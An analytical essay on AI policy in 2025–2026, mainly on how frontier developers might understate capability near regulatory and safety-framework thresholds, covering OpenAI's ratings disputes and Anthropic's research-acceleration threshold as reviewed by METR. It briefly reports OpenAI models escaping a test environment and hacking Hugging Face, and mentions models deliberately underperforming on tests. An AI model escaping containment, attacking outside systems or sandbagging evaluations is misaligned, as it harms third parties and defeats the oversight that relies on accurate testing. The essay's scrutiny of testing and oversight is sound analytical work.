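OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after years of anticipation. It performed about as well as models the company already sold. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport found it "just fine". An opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, raised the possibility that chief executives commit securities fraud when they promise investors what they know they cannot achieve.

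Two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, which shouldn't happen if one had begun to improve itself rapidly (Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025)). Sacks didn't deny that AI was improving, and he allowed that the situation could change. He described the current state as "Goldilocks", with five American companies competing vigorously and no model dominating (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent human-level AI a harmful distraction that was now effectively proven wrong.

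Others saw no slowdown. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that nobody should have expected a leap, because GPT-5 wasn't much larger than earlier models. It warned that the launch might undo policymakers' understanding of how fast AI was moving. Narayanan and Kapoor gained readers from the disappointment, but told them that one product update was poor evidence about the future of AI. They wrote that OpenAI had concentrated on making GPT-5 easier to use, but that its own hype had obscured this.

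Later measurements are evidence against a slowdown. METR's longest time horizon rose from about five hours in January 2026 to at least 16 hours in March, for Mythos Preview. Scores on SWE-bench Verified did rise slowly after GPT-5, but faults in the test were probably a large part of the reason. Sacks's point about competition has held up better, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were still roughly level on Epoch AI's general index in November 2026.

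The administration already favored light regulation when GPT-5 launched. Two weeks earlier, the White House had published an AI plan built around removing regulatory barriers. Disappointment with GPT-5 may have made officials more confident in that policy. Ten months after the launch, the same administration restricted Fable 5.

### Layoffs in the news

Journalists pass on beliefs about AI even when they report on something else. In May 2026 the software company Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts along with deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the press linked the cuts to the deals. Intuit's chief executive said that none of the cuts had to do with AI. More often, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies themselves attribute the cuts to AI. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial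 trouble.

New York asks companies that file notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was involved. By late May only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. That figure may be too low, since employers that mention AI to investors may not want to tell a labour department that they are replacing workers with it.

These stories may affect decisions as well as opinions. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made them because of AI they were already using. Many of the executives were evidently acting on what they believed AI would soon do, although the survey can't show whether that belief came from the news, AI companies or their own trials.

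Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis has had a great deal of press, including three opinion articles in the New York Times that discussed it in depth in a single month of 2025. People leading AI strategy at various companies told the pair that the essay supported an approach they had begun to doubt because of the hype. This is some evidence of influence, but readers who found the essay useless had less reason to get in touch.

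### Campaign money

In November 2025 Sacks blamed hostility to AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Philanthropists fund much of the work on AI's dangers, but their money doesn't fully explain public opinion, since many of the Americans most optimistic about AI also told Annenberg that government had done too little to regulate it. Sacks's own background as a longtime Silicon Valley investor is also relevant (Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*).

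AI companies and their investors helped fund both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

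Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. If it backs only candidates who already have an 80% chance, about 80% of them will win even if its money achieves nothing. Campaign money can also affect AI policy without changing anyone's beliefs about AI. An advertisement can attack a candidate over an unrelated issue, and other legislators may notice who paid for it.

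## Why a developer might understate capability near a regulatory threshold

Most rules for frontier models apply only above some threshold, so a company that dislikes a rule may find it cheaper to persuade officials that its model falls below the threshold than to campaign against the rule.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The European Union has the lowest threshold. As of July 2026, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act classifies such models as posing systemic risk. Their developers must reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Under *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic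 risk.

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If 10^25 operations cost roughly $14 million, as estimated earlier for Anthropic's bill, 10^26 would cost about $140 million. The law requires every developer above that threshold to publish a short report with each new model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million in March does not face them until the following January.

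New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It now uses the same revenue test as California's, and its penalties are much lower than in the original version, which allowed up to $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). Both state laws could still face a federal challenge, because President Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

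| Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Enforced since 2 August 2026 | Reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California: 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish a short report on each new model | No civil penalty for developers below the revenue line |
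| California: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York: frontier developers with $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these thresholds gives OpenAI or Anthropic much reason to understate what a model can do. Both companies earn far more than $500 million, and a poor test result wouldn't reduce the computation they had used. A developer that wanted to stay below 10^25 FLOP would have to train a smaller model or miscount its operations. The main exception is the EU's appeal procedure, where evidence that a model is weak could help a developer avoid the extra duties.

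A model's capability matters more when it reaches a level set in its developer's safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI wrote these levels as voluntary commitments, but a California law, SB 53, now gives them some legal force. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

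### When understating would pay

Suppose a developer's own evidence puts its model above a regulatory threshold. Let K be the burden of being above it, including delays, safeguards and paperwork. Let G be the gain from being seen as capable, p the chance that someone detects an understatement, and F the penalty if they do.

A developer that reports accurately gains G and pays K. A developer that understates gives up G and avoids K, but faces an expected penalty of pF. Understating pays when −pF is greater than G − K, which is the same as

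K − G > pF

With invented figures of K = $100 million, G = $30 million and F = $200 million, understating saves $70 million (K − G) and has an expected cost of $200 million × p, so it pays if p is below 0.35.

The developer might also tell investors the truth in private. If investors are the audience whose opinion matters, it would then keep G, and understating would be worthwhile whenever K > pF, which raises the limit on p to 0.5. Private disclosure is harder for a company with listed shares, as Anthropic now is, because US securities rules generally stop listed companies from giving important information to favoured investors first.

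So far the calculation assumes that a developer caught understating pays the penalty and nothing more. A regulator would probably make it comply as well, so it would also pay K, and its model's real ability would become public. This lowers the limits:

| | Caught developer pays only the penalty | Caught developer must also comply |
|---|---|---|
| Understates to everyone | p below 0.35 | p below 0.26 |
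| Tells investors the truth | p below 0.50 | p below 0.33 |

G depends on which ability the threshold concerns. Few customers would pay more for a model because it is better at helping someone make a pathogen. Many will pay for a model that understands software deeply, which also makes it better at hacking. If G is larger than K, understating loses money even if nobody could detect it. Developers are therefore likely to be more tempted to understate dangerous biological ability than ability in programming or cybersecurity.

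Real penalties are small beside the revenue of the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If delaying a new model by four weeks cost it 1% of its revenue over that period, K would be about $52 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so understating would pay even if detection were certain, unless G or the damage to the company's reputation made up the difference. The EU's maximum is much larger. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of annual revenue, including for supplying misleading information to the Commission. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be about $2 billion. With G at zero, a fine of that size would deter understating if the chance of detection were above 2.6%.

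The chance that a developer would be caught understating capability is hard to estimate. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information within about three weeks of getting its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Employees can also report their own company through a confidential channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

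Detection also becomes more likely with time. If an understatement has a 10% chance of being detected each year, the chance that it is detected within five years is 41%. A developer that considers only the first year will underestimate the risk. But an executive who expects to leave in two years, or whose company will have replaced the model by then, may not care about the risk in later years.

### Understating without a false statement

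SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that never looked hard for a dangerous ability can say in good faith that it didn't find one.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of what limited testing does. They place dangers on a single scale and assume that testers report the highest level they manage to demonstrate. A test can miss an ability the AI system has but can't find one it lacks, so any error makes the system seem less dangerous. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold is

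1 − e^(−rd)

where r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the system is past the threshold. For a system one unit past the threshold, a sensitivity of 2 gives an 86% chance of noticing. Cut the sensitivity to 0.5 and the chance falls to 39%. The average estimate falls short of the system's true level by about 1/r, so halving the sensitivity doubles the error.

A developer that wanted a low estimate could simply build fewer tests for abilities above the threshold. So could one that was short of time, and Bova and colleagues identify competition between companies as a cause of poor testing. The published result would look the same in both cases. (A developer can also deliberately make a model perform below its ability on tests.)

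Threshold definitions also leave room for a developer to understate capability. One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended systems. Someone has to decide whether, for example, four systems count as "many", and whether the model's worst exploit was severe enough.

Timing can also help a developer understate capability. The developer decides when to run its final tests, and it can use a model internally while it considers the results. SB 53 requires the report on a new model only when the developer releases the model, although large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

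Finally, a developer can move the threshold. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It might do so because it has learned that the old threshold was badly placed, or because its next model is about to cross it. A change made shortly before a model would have crossed the threshold would suggest the second reason but not prove it, because a developer learns most about a threshold when a model comes close to it.

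### French firms and Volkswagen

Firms in other industries respond to regulatory thresholds. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found that firms clustered just below 50 employees and that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50. They estimated that the laws' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

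A firm can join the cluster just below a staffing threshold by not hiring or by under-reporting its staff. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller cluster in payroll records than in firms' own declarations, which suggests that many of the firms had under-reported. If AI developers behave the same way, a threshold based on self-reported capability will produce more understatement than one based on something officials can count.

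The comparison has limits. A French firm with 49 employees gains little from being seen as larger, so its G is close to zero, but an AI developer sells capability, so it gains from being seen as more capable. France also has enough firms for a cluster to be visible, whereas only thirteen organisations had published AI safety frameworks by October 2025. Even if half of them understated their capabilities, there would be too few ratings to show a clear pattern.

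Volkswagen had far more to lose than a firm with 49 employees. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software, and Volkswagen has said the scandal cost it more than €30 billion.

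If the software had saved Volkswagen €3 billion (an invented figure), a €30 billion penalty would have made cheating worthwhile only if the chance of detection was below 10%. The company's engineers and managers either thought the chance was very low or didn't expect so large a penalty. A high maximum fine may therefore deter less than this calculation suggests, because decision-makers may not believe it will apply to them.

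Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests for about six years without being caught. University researchers exposed the difference between the cars' emissions in tests and on the road by putting portable equipment in ordinary cars and driving them around, which needed no cooperation from the manufacturer. Outsiders can check an AI model in a similar way only once it is on sale.

The Volkswagen case shows that a large company with a valuable reputation may defraud a regulator when the test is predictable and the saving is large enough. It is only one notorious case, though, and is not evidence of how many companies cheat.

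### Do AI companies test their models too gently?

Critics have accused the leading developers of drawing out too little of their models' capability in safety tests, and outside testers have sometimes obtained much higher scores. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed by METR, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous version. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but METR's set-up evidently made far more difference than the newer model did.

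Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on a single attempt. It later recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72.

The critics also complain that companies rarely explain why a result means a model is safe. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and approached the top of a fourth. OpenAI rated the model below High, and wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. It didn't say which result would have changed the rating. DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

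All these errors and omissions favour a lower rating, as we would expect if developers had an incentive to understate capability, but they could also come from haste. DeepMind published the higher score itself, which a company determined to understate would be unlikely to do. Anthropic, reviewing its own testing in 2024, likewise admitted to missing basic elicitation techniques.

Comparing a company's safety tests with the benchmarks in its advertisements could help show whether it understated capability deliberately or through haste. If the company allowed ten attempts on a programming benchmark but only one on a test of bioweapons knowledge, it would need to explain the difference. If it were equally careless with both, haste would be more likely. A difference wouldn't prove that anyone intended to mislead, because safety teams may have smaller budgets than marketing teams.

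### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what other companies do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen safety frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six explicitly or implicitly judged a company's models against its competitors'. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

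Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and if lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promises to admit this publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, allowed something similar only in an extreme emergency, but its 2024 revision allowed it more broadly. Google DeepMind, however, removed one such line in September 2025.

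The companies argue that strict safeguards on their own models protect nobody if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it pointed out that weaker public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

Williams and colleagues reply that a company would need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work, though it often struggles to judge its own. Some risks also grow with the number of users, so a second unprotected model adds to the harm from the first. Small concessions can also accumulate, so if six companies in turn each accept 5% more risk than the last, the total increase is 34%.

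Under these clauses, a company that can drop its costly safeguards by pointing to a rival has a lower K, so it gains less by understating its own model's capability. It gains instead by overstating the rival's capability and finding fault with the rival's safeguards. Companies might then describe their own models accurately to officials but make exaggerated claims about their rivals' models.

Under Meta's framework, a model's rating can depend on what competitors have built. The framework counts a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so two equally dangerous models could both fall below the threshold because neither is unique. Williams and colleagues found no clear account of how Meta applies this test, and the clauses alone don't show that any company has used them to relax a safeguard.

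### Two disputes over OpenAI's ratings

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the model was OpenAI's first to receive a High rating in cybersecurity. The group argued that the rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

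OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had no definitive measure of autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led all others on benchmarks of autonomous work. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, disagreed that the framework was ambiguous.

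OpenAI's system card described the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Customers could easily read that as autonomy. The two descriptions can both be true, since a task that runs for hours under a programmer's supervision differs from weeks of independent work. But they also fit the payoff model, which predicts that a company will stress an ability to buyers while denying that it crosses a safety threshold.

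The dispute was about what the framework required, and nobody accused OpenAI of hiding a test result. OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the document it published with the model. This openness is some evidence of good faith, although a company that interprets its own rules has an obvious reason to prefer the less demanding reading. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

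A second dispute followed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Critics thought at least one of the models met the definition of Critical in OpenAI's framework, which calls for halting further development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The Midas Project's founder said a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not cover "all severity levels" (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating, but promised a technical report after its review.

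OpenAI confirmed in August that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High. The other was more capable and unreleased, so outsiders had less chance to check its rating.

### Ratings that erred on the side of caution

Developers have also treated models as past a threshold before establishing that they were. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse, though it hadn't established that the model needed them. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic explained that evaluating whether a model needs such protections is inherently difficult and takes longer as models approach a threshold. Two months later OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, a High rating in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

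OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In the system card for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had rated that model below High and predicted that other models would reach the threshold soon.

The biological ratings fit the theory poorly, because a developer should gain least from seeming capable in biology. But K was probably small, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens inconveniences hardly anyone except some biologists. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the stricter protections, so the precaution covered only its most capable model.

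Caution can also be in a company's own interest. Suppose safeguards cost 100, and a model above the threshold would, without them, cause a disaster that costs the company 1,000. The company should then add safeguards whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its model is above the threshold. On these figures, a developer that waited for definitive evidence would be reckless with its own money as well as with public safety.

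A better test is a high rating that heavily burdens the developer, as with OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company reached this conclusion only the night before, while its tests were still under way. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it made Astra its first model with a Critical rating, and disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks.

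OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating, since the definition still required exploits of all severity levels, but it didn't. This is better evidence against systematic understating than the biological ratings are. But OpenAI's models had hacked another company a few weeks earlier, and critics were publicly asking why it hadn't used its highest rating, so an understatement would have been unusually likely to be exposed. Astra's hacking ability was also worth advertising. The September announcement included a perfect score on a benchmark of exploits and the discovery of unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, which would interest any company that wanted to test its own defences.

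## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

OpenAI rated Astra Critical less than four weeks after it began to suspect that the model might be. Anthropic took longer to decide whether AI had sped up its research enough to cross a threshold in its own safety framework. It told the public in August 2026 that the threshold had not been crossed, then told investors in November that it had. Between those dates, it let METR read the private version of its August risk report and study the data behind it. Outsiders can therefore compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote internally, which is rarely possible when a developer rates its own models.

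### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other, which caused the dispute, is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that meets three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
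2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

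Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to speed up by even more than that. They need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster helps only up to a point. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, and guesses that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though she calls this very uncertain. She works at METR but didn't take part in its study of Anthropic.

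Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to do ambitious research on security and to log all critical work on AI development. It would use AI to search those logs for threats, including misconduct by staff or by AI systems. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. At least one outside expert must review its reports on this work.

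None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training models. It has promised to delay development, if necessary, only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similarly capable model. Anthropic probably didn't have such evidence in November 2026, when OpenAI's best public model scored about the same as Anthropic's on Epoch AI's general index.

The threshold is part of a company policy that Anthropic calls voluntary. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so failing to carry out these plans would not necessarily expose it to the state's penalty for developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

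### February's survey and the missing answer

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff mentioned at the start. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

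In the survey's most important question, staff rated how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether a higher safety level applied, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

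Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to ask what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it read only summaries of the exchanges.

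METR accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a field of research. METR also criticized Anthropic for considering only full automation, a criticism that became more important later in the year. AI that did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. METR recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its methods used computing power.

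Anthropic had the right to veto this review. It let METR publish and redacted nothing.

### August's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covered models as they stood on 15 July. That 30-day gap is the longest Anthropic's policy allows. The company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. One reason was that its models had saturated its best tests of research tasks.

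In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

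The public statement was accurate by that measure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader told only that the number is below two might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The judgement also affected how soon outsiders could challenge it. Anthropic's policy would have required a full external review if the company had concluded that a model in the report crossed the threshold and the public version of the report was significantly redacted. Anthropic would have asked the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested a review anyway but hadn't. Under a separate arrangement, METR reviewed the section on automated research and published its disagreement 83 days after the report came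 out.

### How METR measured the acceleration

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff. The work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

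METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. The index can still distinguish between models after some of its benchmarks have saturated. METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
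| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval allows for chance variation in the scores but assumes that METR chose the right method. The wider range shows how much the answer depends on the method, and at one end of it, Anthropic's progress has hardly accelerated.

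METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. For example, if its index seemed to rise by 10 points a year at first and by 19 points a year later, the ratio would be 1.9. If the earlier rise was really 13.6 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then overstate their models' capabilities, and adding them to the trend could hide part of a real acceleration at Anthropic.

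The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

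METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was less sure of its estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Staff at Anthropic informally reported that AI was making them about 12 times as fast, close to Cotra's estimate of ten. But METR had warned in May that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so the match may be partly luck.

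On 5 November METR published its estimate of the acceleration along with its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR therefore objected less to Anthropic's conclusion than to how little doubt about it the public could see.

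### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR finished its work, and Anthropic changed what it told investors about the threshold twice in just over two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the three versions of Anthropic's S-1.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
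| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress |

METR's reports came out between the second and third versions. Anthropic had the right to redact them before publication, so it probably knew METR's main findings when it wrote "may imminently meet". On 6 November Cotra argued publicly that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had stayed silent after that, shareholders might have complained that it had left out something important, so securities law may have motivated the declaration as much as candour did.

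Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the declaration. It wrote in the system card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the declaration, because the threshold also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects. But the policy requires a full external review for a report on a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model, so it is unclear whether the rule will apply to its next risk report.

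Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

At the end of the month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced two practical steps that the policy did not require. One was the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run. The other, an experiment, was a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This wait directly slows the process that the threshold is about, in which each model helps to build the next.

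### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say when a finding depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help its competitors speed up their own work.

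The missing material includes forecasts of how future models will score, METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Those reasons are directly relevant to the threshold's second condition. People outside the two organisations can examine and dispute the estimate of 1.9, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

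Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. If it has found ways to double its pace, publishing them would help competitors do the same, and the company has been warning that AI is already advancing too quickly. But the same details are also trade secrets. A company that cared only about profit would probably have redacted much the same passages, so the redactions are weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

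Anthropic could have redacted any non-public information, but it left in the figure of 1.97 and the private admission that it might already exceed a factor of two. That choice is more revealing than its redactions. Neither detail would have helped a competitor much, and both embarrassed Anthropic by showing that it had been less certain than it told the public. A company determined to hide the discrepancy would not have given METR the private report.

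However, METR got access only two days before Anthropic published the August report, too late to influence it. Between 15 July and the declaration on 10 November, 118 days passed. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in almost eight months.

Even publishing all the redacted evidence might not end the argument. METR cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study but thinks Congress should subpoena the complete version.

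### Why the declaration came in November

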